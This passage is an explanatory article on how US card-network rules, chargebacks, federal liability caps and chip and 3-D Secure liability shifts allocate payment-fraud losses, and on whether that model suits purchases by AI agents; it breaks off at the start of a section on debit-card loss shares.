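# How card-network rulebooks allocate fraud loss, and whether the model fits AI agents

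## Who takes part in a card payment, and what the law settles first

A card network is a company, such as Visa or Mastercard, that connects banks, routes card payments between them and writes the rules its member banks must follow. Among other things, its rulebook determines who pays for a fraudulent payment. Suppose a thief buys a laptop with a stolen card number. By the time the cardholder refuses the bill, the shop has shipped the laptop and the bank has paid the shop. In the United States, federal law limits how much of the loss the cardholder can bear. Whether the bank or the shop bears the rest depends mostly on contracts whose terms the network drafts.

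When parties set and enforce rules by contract instead of relying on legislation or courts, the arrangement is usually called private ordering. American retail payments depend on it heavily. In *Clarifying liability for twenty-first-century payment fraud*, a 2013 Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago article, Dhameja, Jacob and Porter found that no single regulator or industry body was in charge of retail payments, and described the industry as largely self-governing.

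The networks have begun to extend their rules to purchases by AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as buying, for a person or firm without approval of each step. In April 2026 Visa described such agents as "searching, deciding, and ultimately paying" on behalf of consumers and businesses. Visa also reports live purchases by agents in Europe, within limits that the user sets. It says more than 30 card-issuing banks are taking part, along with merchants that include the travel site lastminute.com. A framework for agent payments followed on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Whether rules of this kind could allocate the harm that agents do is an easier question for a wrong purchase, where everyone involved already belongs to the payment system, than for harm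 to people who have no contract with anyone in it. In both cases, the answer depends on what the rules do for ordinary cards and on how much the law settles before the rules apply.

### One purchase, step by step

Take a $120 pair of headphones from an online shop. The cardholder buys them and the merchant sells them. The issuer is the bank that gave the cardholder the card. The acquirer is the bank or processor that takes card payments on the merchant's behalf and answers to the network for that merchant. The network connects issuer and acquirer. (Not every network has all five parties: Ballen and Fox (2008), in *The Role of Private Sector Payment Rules and a Proposed Approach*, point to American Express and Discover as networks where the company that issues the card may also serve as the acquirer.)

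Authorisation comes first and takes a second or two. The merchant's website sends the card details and the amount to the acquirer, which forwards them through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the account is open, that it has enough credit or money, and that the purchase does not look like fraud, then approves or declines the payment. If the issuer's systems are down, the network can answer in its place, and under Visa (2024) the issuer is responsible for that answer too. No money has moved at this stage. An approval does not prove that the cardholder made the purchase, so an approved payment can still turn out to be fraudulent.

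Clearing is the exchange of the final records. The merchant submits the completed sale to its acquirer, usually once the goods ship. The acquirer sends the record through the network, and the issuer posts $120 to the cardholder's account. The network calculates what each bank owes.

In settlement, the issuer pays the acquirer the transaction amount minus a fee that the issuer keeps, and the acquirer pays the merchant after deducting its own charge. Mastercard (2026) requires the acquirer to pay the merchant for every transaction the acquirer properly takes on. But the merchant's contract may allow the acquirer to hold back some money as a reserve against chargebacks, which are reversals that issuers use to recover the money for disputed payments.

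With a credit card, the issuer has now lent the cardholder $120 and will send a bill. With a debit card, the money has already left the cardholder's bank account. Either way, the merchant usually has its money before the cardholder reads the statement, so a fraud dispute is nearly always about taking money back from someone who already has it.

### How the rulebook binds

The network contracts with banks. Visa's rulebook governs the relationship between Visa, its member banks and their agents, and under its own terms gives outsiders no rights or claims "of any kind". A cardholder who thinks a bank has broken a Visa rule therefore has no claim against Visa under the rulebook. On its website, Visa tells cardholders to call the issuer with questions about a transaction and refers merchants to their agreement with the acquirer.

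The rules bind merchants indirectly, through their agreements with acquirers. Visa requires every acquirer to have a written agreement with each merchant that commits the merchant to Visa's rules on card acceptance, risk management and processing. Mastercard similarly lists rules whose substance every merchant agreement must contain. An acquirer that submits payments for a merchant without an agreement in force risks a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each such merchant. Some merchants sign up through a company known as a payment facilitator, which has its own arrangement with an acquirer.

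The chain is effective because the acquirer is liable for its merchants. Under Mastercard's rules, the acquirer is responsible to the network and the other banks if any of its merchants fails to comply. It remains responsible for chargebacks even if it left a required term out of the merchant's contract. Visa's rules for the United States make an acquirer responsible for the transactions it submits, whether or not it can return them to the merchant. If the headphone shop goes bankrupt the week after a fraud, the acquirer bears a loss that the rules had assigned to the shop.

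So the acquirer has a strong reason to investigate merchants before signing them and to monitor them afterwards, and Mastercard requires it to do both. The network thus gets thousands of merchants supervised without having a contract with any of them. Whether the model transfers to AI agents depends largely on whether anyone could fill the acquirer's role, with money at stake and the power to cut off a bad agent.

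The network holds much of the power in this arrangement. Mastercard reserves the sole right to interpret and enforce its rules. Visa may change its rules at any time, and when it bars a merchant from the system, the acquirer must end that merchant's agreement by a date Visa sets. But where a Visa rule conflicts with a country's law, the law prevails, and American law is quite specific about the cardholder's share of a fraud loss.

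### The legal caps on the cardholder's loss

In *An examination of the fraud liability shift in consumer card-based payment systems* (2009), Douglass assumes that nobody will recover anything from the thief. One of the innocent parties must then bear the loss, and without a law or rule to the contrary, that party would be the cardholder.

Congress changed this in the 1970s. Banks had been mailing live credit cards to people who never asked for them, and thieves stole some from the mail. In 1970 Congress amended the Truth in Lending Act, a 1968 law that at first dealt with disclosing the cost of loans, to ban unsolicited credit cards and cap what a cardholder could owe for someone else's use of a card. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers debit cards, followed in 1978 as cash machines and other electronic transfers reached ordinary bank accounts. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed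 regulations under both laws, Regulation Z for credit cards and Regulation E for debit cards. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now publishes Regulation Z with an official commentary.

For credit cards, the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use is capped at $50 or the amount the thief obtained before the issuer was notified, whichever is less. Reporting late does not raise the $50 cap. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines unauthorised use as use by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority", from which the cardholder receives no benefit.

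The issuer can charge the cardholder the $50 only if it has provided some means of identifying the card's user, such as a signature or a photograph. A card number typed into a website does not identify the person using it. Under the official commentary, the cardholder therefore owes nothing when someone without authority orders goods by telephone or internet with only the details printed on the card. The issuer must also conduct a reasonable investigation, and it cannot automatically reject a claim because the cardholder declined to file a police report.

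How much a cardholder owes for debit card fraud depends on how quickly they notify the bank. *Overview of Key Federal Regulatory Consumer Protections by Payment Method* (2012), from the FDIC, a federal bank regulator, gives two deadlines: two business days after the cardholder learns of the loss or theft, and 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorised transfer. According to Douglass, a cardholder who meets the first deadline owes at most $50, while one who misses it owes up to $500, of which no more than $50 can come from fraud during those first two days.

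Suppose a thief takes $300 in the two business days after the cardholder finds the card missing, and another $400 after that but before the cardholder calls the bank. The cardholder owes $50 of the first amount and all of the second, or $450. If the later thefts had come to $2,000, the cardholder's liability would have been capped at $500. If the cardholder had called on the second day, they would have owed only $50.

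Missing the 60-day deadline is far worse, because the cardholder then has unlimited liability for fraud between the sixtieth day and the report. If the thief has only the card number and the card itself isn't missing, the two-day period never starts. Ballen and Fox note that the customer's liability then depends on how soon they report the fraud after receiving the statement.

Carelessness does not raise any of these debit limits. Regulation E also has its own test for an unauthorised transfer, which is that it was made "without actual authority". The test does not mention implied or apparent authority. The difference between the two tests seems minor when a stranger has stolen a card, but much more significant when an agent exceeds the permission the cardholder gave it.

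Credit cardholders have the better deal overall. America's Credit Unions makes the same comparison in *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser*, but regrets the result because credit unions issue cards.

The law protects businesses less than consumers. The credit-card cap covers businesses, but an issuer may agree different terms with an organisation that has ten or more employee cards, and the debit limits apply only to consumers. A firm that uses an AI agent to make purchases may therefore start with much less legal protection than a consumer who does the same.

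### The networks' zero-liability promises

The card networks add their own protection for cardholders to the legal caps on liability. Visa requires issuers to reduce a cardholder's liability to zero once the cardholder reports an unauthorised transaction. Mastercard revised its US rule limiting cardholder liability with effect from 17 October 2014. According to the Nilson Report, a card-industry newsletter, Mastercard later became the first network to make zero liability a global rule, though issuers in most regions outside Europe had already largely adopted the practice.

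The promise adds less protection than advertised. If a thief steals a credit card number and uses it online, the law already ensures that the cardholder bears none of the loss. The promise adds more for debit cards, and for physical cards that a thief uses before the owner notices.

Visa's version excludes corporate cards, purchasing cards and anonymous prepaid cards, and it allows an issuer to charge a cardholder more if substantial evidence shows fraud or negligence in handling the card. A careless debit cardholder can therefore lose Visa's more generous protection but keep that of Regulation E, under which negligence makes no difference.

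Douglass argues that networks volunteer zero liability for a commercial reason, because people who feel safe use their cards more and networks depend on transaction volume. But cardholders who never pay for fraud also have less reason to guard their cards, a problem economists call moral hazard. Douglass thinks this "almost certainly, at least at the margins" raises total losses. The article cites a Canadian survey in which 60 per cent of people did not shield their PIN when they believed no one was watching, and 37 per cent did not even when they thought someone could see. The survey shows carelessness, but it does not show that zero liability causes it, since there was no comparison group of people who would have had to pay. Douglass considers higher cardholder liability politically and commercially unfeasible, and looks instead for improvement in how losses are split between issuers and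 merchants.

### What the law leaves to the networks

Both statutes protect the consumer against the bank. As Douglass describes them, they make the issuer absorb everything above the cardholder's cap and allocate the loss no further. Neither limits what a merchant can lose to card fraud. Ballen and Fox likewise note that neither of the regulations addresses how far the consumer's bank may pass its loss back to others in the payment system. The networks have filled this gap with detailed rules that depend on factors such as whether the issuer authorised the payment, when the claim entered the system and what kind of merchant made the sale.

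Ballen and Fox think this division of labour is right and urge legislators to leave the rules between banks alone. They base their case on twenty years of growth in debit cards, prepaid cards and electronic cheque processing, all of which private rules made possible without the wait for a statute. Both practised at a firm that advises the financial industry, and this growth is better evidence that private rules help new products spread than that they place losses on the right party. Douglass is more sceptical and argues that reducing fraud across the whole system is often not the main aim of either the public laws or the private rules.

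In 2009, when American shoppers still swiped and signed, cardholders rarely bore any significant fraud loss. Issuers generally bore it when the card was physically present, provided the merchant could produce a signed receipt. Merchants generally bore it for card-not-present payments (online, by post or by telephone). An online merchant could avoid the loss only by checking the billing address when it sought authorisation, delivering to that address and keeping proof of delivery. If a thief had the headphones sent somewhere else, the merchant lacked that defence, and the issuer, having credited the cardholder, could recover the $120 from the merchant's side through a chargeback.

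## How a chargeback moves the loss to the merchant

A chargeback starts when a cardholder tells the issuer that a charge is wrong. Visa uses the term "dispute" for the procedure that follows, and its April 2024 rules give the banks a set number of days for each step. Visa revises the rules about twice a year, so some deadlines may have changed since then.

### From the cardholder's claim to Visa's ruling

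The issuer must first try to let the charge stand. If it can't, and it has already billed the cardholder, it must credit the disputed amount. American debit cardholders who report an unauthorised payment should normally get provisional credit within five business days, unless the issuer decides the claim needs more investigation and the law allows the delay. Holders of Visa Infinite, a premium card, get the credit immediately. The credit is provisional because the issuer may be able to charge the cardholder again if the claim fails.

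Next the issuer picks a category. Visa has four:

- Fraud covers payments that the cardholder denies making or authorising.
- Authorisation covers payments that a merchant put through after a decline, or without valid approval.
- Processing errors include a wrong amount, a wrong currency and a duplicate charge.
- Consumer disputes are complaints about the sale itself, for instance that the goods never came, arrived broken or were counterfeit, or that a refund never appeared.

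Mastercard groups its chargebacks in much the same way, as fraud, authorisation problems, point-of-interaction errors and cardholder disputes.

The choice of category affects what the merchant has to prove. Suppose a cardholder objects to a $120 charge for headphones. "I never ordered these" is a fraud claim, while "I ordered these and they never came" is a consumer dispute. A courier's delivery record may defeat the complaint about non-delivery. It does much less against the denial, because a thief can take in a parcel too. (A wrong purchase by an AI agent fits neither description neatly.)

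For fraud, the issuer has 120 calendar days from the payment's processing date to file a chargeback, and it must report the fraud to Visa first. Some complaints about delayed delivery, such as those about pre-orders and travel, can come as late as 540 days, according to *Stop BFCM chargebacks before they ship* by Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services.

Once the issuer files the dispute, the acquirer returns the disputed amount to the issuer and seeks to recover it from the merchant. Visa's *Merchant Dispute Resolution Best Practices* (2019) gives the merchant two options: accept the dispute and pay, or reject it and send supporting documents to the acquirer's side.

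If the merchant contests the chargeback, the next steps depend on the dispute category. In a consumer dispute or a processing-error case, the acquirer has 30 days to respond, and its response brings the money back. The issuer then has 30 days to press the claim again, a step Visa calls pre-arbitration, and the acquirer has another 30 days to answer. If neither bank concedes, the issuer has 10 days to ask Visa for a ruling.

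In a fraud or authorisation case, the merchant does not get the money back just by submitting evidence. The acquirer has 30 days to make a pre-arbitration attempt, in which it asks the issuer to reconsider. The issuer then has 30 days to agree or refuse, and keeps the money in the meantime. If it refuses, the acquirer has 10 days to file for arbitration with Visa. In a dispute over faulty goods, the issuer has to file instead. If the cardholder and both banks use all the time they have, a fraud case reaches arbitration about 190 days after the purchase.

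A bank that misses a response deadline forfeits the case. An issuer can normally dispute a payment only once, and an acquirer can respond to the original dispute only once.

Visa decides arbitration cases itself, and only the two banks are parties. It applies the rules that were in force on the date of the purchase but may also consider other factors, such as fairness, at its sole discretion. It can assign the whole loss to one bank or split it between them, and the bank it holds responsible also pays the review fee. According to Chargeflow, Visa has charged $600 for a ruling since 1 April 2025. A bank can appeal only if it has new evidence and the disputed amount is at least $5,000, so the first ruling is final for an ordinary online order.

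### Why the online merchant loses by default

To charge back an online purchase as fraud, the issuer has to certify that the cardholder denies authorising the payment or taking part in it. The issuer must either have obtained this denial securely, for instance through the cardholder's online banking login, or submit a signed letter. It does not have to show that anyone stole the card or who used it.

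When a cardholder denies making a payment in a shop, the denial alone is not enough for the issuer to charge it back as fraud. The issuer can do so only in limited situations, such as when a clerk typed in the card number by hand or the terminal could not read a chip. If the terminal read the card electronically, the merchant has a record that the card was there. An online merchant has only a card number, an address and some details of an internet connection, all of which a thief can supply.

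The issuer's approval of the payment is generally no defence for the merchant. But Visa bars the chargeback in several cases where the issuer had a good chance to stop the fraud. The issuer cannot charge back a payment it approved after reporting fraud on the card, or a payment within the United States that it approved even though the card's three-digit security code did not match. It also cannot file a fraud dispute on an account where it has already started more than 35 disputes in the previous 120 days. The most important exception is a liability shift, under which the issuer usually keeps the loss if it confirmed the cardholder's identity through 3-D Secure, a protocol for checking identity during an online purchase.

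If no exception applies, the merchant needs what Visa calls compelling evidence. Visa's list for online purchases includes:

- photographs or emails that link the cardholder to the person who received the goods;
- a signature or identification from someone who collected the order in person;
- proof of delivery to an address that matched the issuer's records;
- proof that a member of the cardholder's household or family made the purchase;
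- at least three details, such as a login, a phone number and a delivery address, that also appeared in an earlier purchase the cardholder did not dispute.

The issuer can still refuse, but it must normally contact the cardholder, review the evidence and explain why the cardholder still objects. Outside Europe, it can skip this in a fraud case by certifying that the name and address the merchant supplied are not the cardholder's. With ordinary compelling evidence, the merchant therefore gets another review from the same bank that charged the payment back. If the issuer refuses, the merchant's side can only accept the loss or go to arbitration.

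A stronger form of proof, called Compelling Evidence 3.0, requires the merchant to show that the same card paid for two earlier purchases, made between 120 and 365 days before the dispute, and that the issuer reported neither as fraud. The disputed purchase must share a device or IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) with the earlier ones, along with at least one further detail, such as the customer's login or full delivery address. The merchant must also describe what it sold each time and certify when it provided the goods.

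The minimum age makes sense because it gives the cardholder about four months to object to the earlier purchases. As worded, the 2024 rules also make it harder for the issuer to refuse, because it needs new documents or information of its own and cannot rely on the cardholder's continued denial.

This helps a merchant when a regular customer denies a real order. It rarely helps against a thief, whose device and address won't match the cardholder's earlier orders, and it can't help with a first-time customer. It also works best when customers order from their own devices, and an AI agent may order from a different one.

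### A $400 order on a stolen card

Suppose a thief uses a stolen credit card number to order a $400 camera from an online shop. The camera cost the shop $250, and the shop's acquirer charges it an illustrative $20 for each chargeback. The table shows each party's running gain or loss, excluding the percentage fees on the original sale.

| After this step | Cardholder | Issuer | Acquirer | Merchant |
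|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop ships the camera and collects $400; the issuer bills the cardholder | −$400 | $0 | $0 | +$150 |
| The issuer credits the cardholder | $0 | −$400 | $0 | +$150 |
| The issuer files the chargeback | $0 | $0 | −$400 | +$150 |
| The acquirer takes $400 and its fee from the shop | $0 | $0 | +$20 | −$270 |

The thief keeps the camera, and the shop loses $270, which is what it paid for the camera plus the fee. At a profit of $150 an order, the shop needs two more good sales to recover. A shop with thinner margins is much worse off. If the camera had cost it $360, it would have lost $380 and would need ten more good sales at a profit of $40 each.

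If the shop takes the dispute to arbitration and loses, its loss rises from $270 to $870, assuming its acquirer passes on the $600 fee. If it wins, it gets its $400 back and the issuer pays the fee. Arbitration therefore makes sense only if the shop has a better than 60 per cent chance of winning. If the dispute were over $5,000, a chance of about 11 per cent would be enough. When the card really was stolen, the shop's chances are poor unless one of the exceptions applies, so it is usually better off taking the loss.

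The issuer faces the same fee if the acquirer files, and losing would cost it $1,000 in this case, since it cannot bill the cardholder for a stranger's fraud. That should discourage an issuer from defending a hopeless case. But the issuer already holds the money, and it risks the fee only if the merchant's side does so first.

### When the cardholder did make the purchase

Some cardholders deny purchases they made. Merchants call this friendly fraud, a term that can cover anything from deliberate theft to honest mistakes. A customer may want to keep a camera without paying for it, forget about a subscription, or fail to recognise the name on a statement.

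Purchases by relatives are harder to classify. Visa lets a merchant contest a chargeback with evidence that someone in the cardholder's household made the purchase. The federal definition of unauthorised use depends on whether that person had authority to use the card, so a teenager's order on a parent's card might not count as fraud under Visa's rules but could still be unauthorised in law.

Issuers certify honest and false denials in the same way, so it is hard to tell how common false claims are. SeamlessChex's *2026 Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program Guide* puts friendly fraud at roughly 75 per cent of all disputes and credits the figure to Visa. SeamlessChex sells payment services to merchants and has an interest in making the problem look large. Its guide is also unreliable on the 2026 limit for merchants in Visa's monitoring programme, which it gives as 0.9 per cent; a Visa fact sheet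 (2025) gives 1.5 per cent. The 75 per cent figure is therefore better treated as an industry claim than as a measurement. Even a much lower share would matter to merchants, because a cardholder risks little by making a false claim and the merchant loses by default.

A merchant that believes a customer is lying can still try to collect the debt outside the card system, though this is seldom worth the trouble for $400. Many merchants will find it cheaper to accept the dispute early. Visa's Rapid Dispute Resolution service lets them do this, but they give up the right to contest the dispute. Settling this way also generally keeps disputes out of the ratio that Visa uses to monitor merchants.

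### How the networks make the result stick

Banks can enforce a chargeback without suing because they settle through Visa's systems every day. If the losing bank doesn't credit the other in time, Visa moves the money itself. The acquirer then has to recover the loss from the merchant, and bears it if the merchant has gone out of business. The *Visa Ecosystem Risk Programs Guide* (Visa, 2024) requires acquirers to have written policies, approved by the board or an executive committee, for vetting and monitoring merchants.

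Acquirers protect themselves by holding reserves. Suppose a shop sells $50,000 of goods a month and its acquirer holds back 10 per cent of sales for six months. After six months, the acquirer holds $30,000 of the shop's money, enough to cover 75 chargebacks of $400. Six months is a sensible period because a fraud claim can arrive four months after the sale. Honest merchants also have to wait half a year for part of their income.

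Visa also monitors acquirers and merchants through the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, which replaced separate programmes for fraud and disputes in 2025. Each month, Visa divides the number of fraud reports and disputes on card-not-present payments by the number of settled payments, so a $4 dispute counts as much as a $400 one.

The thresholds in Visa's fact sheet are:

| Who | Level | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
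| Acquirer, across all its merchants | Above Standard | 0.5% or more |
| Acquirer, across all its merchants | Excessive | 0.7% or more |
| Merchant, in the US, Canada, the EU and Asia-Pacific | Excessive | 1.5% or more since 1 April 2026 (previously 2.2%) |

In these four regions, Visa puts an acquirer or merchant in the programme only if it also has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month. A separate test covers enumeration, in which criminals run many guessed card details through a merchant's checkout to see which work. Visa sets the limit at 300,000 such attempts in a month, if they make up at least 20 per cent of the merchant's authorisation requests.

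A fraud chargeback can count twice, once as a fraud report and once as a dispute, because the issuer has to report the fraud before it files the dispute. If each one counts twice, a merchant with 100,000 online payments a month reaches the 1.5 per cent limit with 750 fraud chargebacks. A claim drops out of the fraud count if the merchant proves in time that it qualifies for Compelling Evidence 3.0, which gives merchants a second reason to keep good records of devices and addresses.

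The fees depend on whose ratio is too high. A payment processor's help page, *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, lists a fee of $8 for each dispute or fraud report at an Excessive merchant, with a grace period for a first breach in 12 months. The merchant with 750 fraud chargebacks would owe $12,000 a month, because each one counts as both a fraud report and a dispute. That is much less than the $300,000 in sales it would lose at $400 an order.

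A merchant can also pay for its acquirer's bad record. According to PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026), when an acquirer breaches its own threshold, fees apply to every merchant in its portfolio with a ratio of 0.5 per cent or more. The fee for each dispute or fraud report counted is $4 if the acquirer is Above Standard and $8 if it is Excessive. An acquirer near its limit therefore has good reason to drop a merchant at 0.8 or 1 per cent, well below the official merchant limit of 1.5 per cent. Small shops may never have 1,500 disputes and fraud reports in a month, but they still add to the acquirer's ratio, so the acquirer can drop them too.

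Visa also monitors issuers for fraud and penalises those that fail to report it. Under the 2024 rules, Visa sends warnings for the first two failures. For a third, it fines the issuer at least $25,000 and suspends its right to file fraud disputes for 90 days. During that time, the issuer would have to absorb losses it could otherwise pass to merchants.

For a merchant, the most serious penalty is expulsion. Visa requires acquirers' contracts to include a right to stop a merchant from accepting Visa cards if its activity may harm the payment system. When an acquirer terminates a merchant for cause, the merchant goes on a list that other acquirers can check before signing new merchants. A merchant on the list may struggle to find another acquirer, and without one it cannot accept Visa cards.

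## How chip cards and online identity checks shifted liability

Card networks use chargebacks to assign losses from past fraud, and the prospect of chargebacks to get banks and merchants to install better security. They create this incentive through a liability shift, a rule that moves fraud loss from one party to another according to which of them used a given security technology. The two main examples cover counterfeit cards in shops, where the technology is the chip, and online purchases, where it is 3-D Secure.

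### The October 2015 rule

The data on a magnetic stripe is the same for every payment, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate of the card. A chip generates a different code for each payment, which makes copied data almost useless at a chip terminal. Chip cards follow a standard called EMV, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa.

Europe moved to chip cards long before the United States did. The networks shifted liability for counterfeit fraud in Europe in 2005, and in 2006 Britain made a PIN the normal way to approve a chip payment. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City notes in a February 2025 briefing on fraud in shops that governments often drove the change abroad, while the payments industry led it in the United States. The American industry moved slowly, and at the end of 2014 less than 1 per cent of the country's card payments used chip cards, according to an article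 on Mondaq, a website for legal briefings.

Until 1 October 2015, the issuer normally bore the loss when a thief used a counterfeit card in an American shop. Since then, under a rule the networks announced in 2011 and 2012, who bears the loss depends on whether the genuine card has a chip and whether the shop's terminal can read one.

| Genuine card | Shop's terminal | Who bears the counterfeit loss |
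|---|---|---|
| No chip | No chip reader | Issuer |
| No chip | Chip reader | Issuer |
| Chip | No chip reader | Merchant |
| Chip | Chip reader | Issuer |

The rule changed who bore the loss in only one of the four cases, when the issuer had switched to chips and the merchant did not support them. The usual summary, that the loss falls on whichever side failed to support the chip, is correct when only one side failed. An issuer that kept sending out magnetic-stripe cards bore the same losses as before, while one that switched to chips could pass some of those losses to merchants that had not upgraded. Merchants could not pass losses to issuers by upgrading, and had to buy new terminals to avoid taking on new losses.

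Some counterfeit fraud remains possible even when both sides have upgraded. A thief can make a fake card with a damaged chip so that the terminal reads the stripe instead. The issuer generally bears that loss.

The kinds of fraud covered by the shift varied by network. Visa limited its shift to counterfeit cards and left its existing rules in place for lost cards, stolen cards and online purchases. Most networks also shifted liability for lost and stolen cards, according to the U.S. Payments Forum (2017), an industry body. Under those rules, a merchant whose chip terminal had no PIN pad could bear the loss if a thief used a stolen card that worked with a PIN, according to a merchant guide from the payment processor Vantiv.

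Fuel pumps had much longer than shops to comply. Visa first set a deadline of October 2017 for pumps and cash machines. Visa's *U.S. Automated Fuel Dispenser EMV Liability Shift Delayed* explains that it then gave pumps until October 2020 because suppliers did not have suitable chip equipment ready. When the pandemic came, Visa (2020) postponed the date again, to 17 April 2021. *Card Firms Postpone EMV Deadline* (Blom, 2020), citing letters from the fuel retailers' trade association, reports that American Express, Discover and Mastercard chose 16 April. Issuers therefore kept bearing counterfeit losses at old pumps for five and a half years after the deadline for shops. Meanwhile, Visa monitored pumps for counterfeit fraud and set thresholds above which a station could face enforcement.

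### The cost of switching

*A Chip Off the Old Block or a New Direction* (Cooper and Zywicki, 2017) cites estimates of about $2 for a chip card, compared with pennies for a magnetic-stripe card, and $500 to $1,000 for a new terminal. At those prices, a bank with 20 million cards would spend about $40 million on chip cards, and a shop with two tills would spend $1,000 to $2,000 on terminals.

Whether the terminals were worth buying depended on what the shop sold. An electronics shop that loses $5,000 a year to counterfeit cards recovers the cost within months, while a café that loses $50 a year may never recover it. Cooper and Zywicki prefer a liability shift to a government mandate because each merchant knows its own risks and can keep its old terminal if a new one would cost more than the fraud.

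But the café's past losses are a poor guide to its future losses, which can rise when other shops upgrade. The remaining terminals that read only magnetic stripes become more attractive to thieves with counterfeit cards. In *A Shift in Liability for Credit Card Fraud*, a law firm's note from the time the rule took effect, Stein predicted that fraudsters would turn to retailers without chip terminals and to online and telephone sales.

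Many merchants disliked the choice, and a class of small merchants brought an antitrust suit against the networks in 2016. Most shops upgraded all the same, though it took several years. Visa published the following counts for the United States:

| Date | Merchant locations taking chip cards | Share of locations | Visa chip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 392,000 | – | 159 million |
| December 2016 | 1.81 million | 39% | 408 million |
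| December 2017 | 2.7 million | 59% | 481 million |
| December 2018 | 3.1 million | 68% | 511 million |
| June 2019 | 3.7 million | 80% | 521 million |

By the end of 2016, issuers had put out most of their chip cards, but three in five merchant locations still could not read them. The figures for the end of 2016 are Visa's, as reported by the payments news site PYMNTS, and the others come from Visa's own updates.

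The Kansas City Fed found that, for credit cards and ordinary debit cards, the share of in-person payments made with a chip card at a chip terminal rose from less than 5 per cent in 2015 to nearly 90 per cent in 2022. Banks and shops had a strong reason to switch even without the liability shift, because hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target and 56 million from Home Depot between the shift's announcement and its deadline. But the timing is good evidence that the deadline mattered. There were almost no chip payments by the end of 2014, after three years of notice, and the number of chip-ready locations more than quadrupled in the 15 months after the deadline.

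### What happened to counterfeit fraud

Visa reported that counterfeit losses at merchants that had upgraded were 47 per cent lower in May 2016 than a year earlier (ABA Banking Journal, 2016). It put the fall at 70 per cent by September 2017 (Visa, 2017), 80 per cent by September 2018 (Visa, 2018) and 87 per cent by March 2019 (Visa, 2019).

The falls across all merchants were smaller: 14 per cent in the first year, 48 per cent by September 2018 and 62 per cent by March 2019. These figures better measure the shift's effect, because a thief deterred by a chip terminal in one shop may go to another shop without one.

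Visa's first-year figures suggest that counterfeit fraud rose at merchants that were not chip-ready. Chip-ready merchants handled 49 per cent of payment volume at the end of 2016, and their counterfeit fraud had fallen by 52 per cent. If they had started with about half of all counterfeit fraud, that drop alone would have cut the total by about 25 per cent. The total fell by only 14 per cent, so fraud at the other merchants would have risen by more than a fifth. This estimate is rough because Visa did not publish each group's starting share, but fraud at the other merchants must have risen unless chip-ready merchants started with 27 per cent or less of the total.

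Visa's results also look better because it mostly measured from late 2015, after two years of rising fraud. The Federal Reserve's *2015 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* (2016) estimated that debit-card fraud losses of all kinds rose by 44 per cent between 2013 and 2015. Some of the later fall in counterfeit fraud may have come from stolen card numbers going out of date.

The Kansas City Fed's debit-card figures are much less encouraging. They cover two kinds of network separately. Dual-message networks, run by Visa, Mastercard and Discover, traditionally relied on signatures, while single-message networks, such as STAR and NYCE, traditionally require a PIN. On the dual-message networks, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 basis points of in-person spending ($9 per $10,000) in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, but was back at 9.1 in 2021. The Kansas City Fed's 2026 update puts it at 8.0 in 2023.

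Part of the disagreement with Visa comes from what each figure measures. Visa counted dollars of counterfeit fraud on its own credit and debit cards, and its figures stop in 2019. The Kansas City Fed divided counterfeit debit fraud by in-person spending, which shrank as a share of all spending as shopping moved online. Counterfeiting became a smaller part of debit-card fraud, and it fell by more than 40 per cent, from 5.4 basis points in 2015 to about 3.1 in 2023, when measured against all spending on the signature networks, including online purchases. It fell by only about 11 per cent when measured against in-person spending alone.

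The Kansas City Fed suspects that skimming kept the rate up. Criminals fit hidden readers to cash machines, tills and fuel pumps to copy the magnetic stripe that most chip cards still carry. They then use the copies at old terminals or on cards with a damaged chip.

Fraud with lost and stolen cards on the signature networks rose from 1.6 basis points in 2015 to 4.8 in 2023. A chip does little to stop someone who has the real card. American credit cards have never generally required a PIN, and the networks stopped requiring signatures in 2018. Cooper and Zywicki defend the decision not to require PINs, arguing that PINs do little against counterfeiting, then the largest kind of card fraud, and slow down every purchase. Their case was stronger in 2017 than it is now. In 2023, in-person fraud cost 14.2 basis points on the signature networks and 5.1 on the PIN networks, compared with 1.0 in Australia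 and 0.7 in the European Economic Area.

These before-and-after figures cannot show what would have happened without the rule. Online shopping grew, the networks dropped signatures and the pandemic changed how people shopped, all within a few years of the deadline. Comparing shops that upgraded with shops that did not is no more reliable, since merchants with the most fraud had the most reason to upgrade early. The fall in counterfeiting at chip terminals is easy to believe because the chip blocks that kind of fraud directly, but it is far less certain how much total fraud the shift prevented.

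### Whether the fraud moved online

In Britain, much of the growth in fraud after the change was online. Losses on British cards rose from £365.2 million in 2010 to £566.0 million in 2017 (King, 2019). Card-not-present fraud accounted for £409.4 million of the 2017 total, or 72 per cent. King says thieves had more reason to go online once chips and PINs protected cards in shops. Spending also grew, and total fraud stayed between 6 and 8 basis points of spending.

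The American evidence that chip cards pushed fraud online is weaker than the usual account suggests. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, published in December 2025, states that chips shifted fraud from shops to remote purchases. But Hayashi's *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (2025) found no surge in the online fraud rate when chips arrived. On the signature debit networks, the rate rose by 2.6 basis points, from 14.3 to 16.9, in the two years before the liability shift, and by less than 2 basis points in the two years after it.

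Hayashi offers two explanations. American thieves could still use skimmed and stolen cards in shops, so they had less reason to move to online fraud. American banks and merchants also already had tools against online fraud by 2015, which other countries lacked when they adopted chips a decade earlier.

Total online fraud grew anyway, largely because people bought more online. American card-not-present debit purchases rose from $621 billion in 2015 to $2.2 trillion in 2023, so losses would have more than tripled even at a constant fraud rate. Online fraud made up 54 per cent of debit-card fraud losses by 2023, but that share alone doesn't show how much was due to thieves changing their methods and how much to shoppers moving online.

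### Who bears debit-card losses now

Every two years, the Federal Reserve asks banks with at least $10 billion in assets what share of the fraud losses on their debit cards fell to banks, merchants and cardholders. The surveys include prepaid cards but not credit cards. The 2015 survey is a good baseline because the new rule applied for only the last three months of that year.

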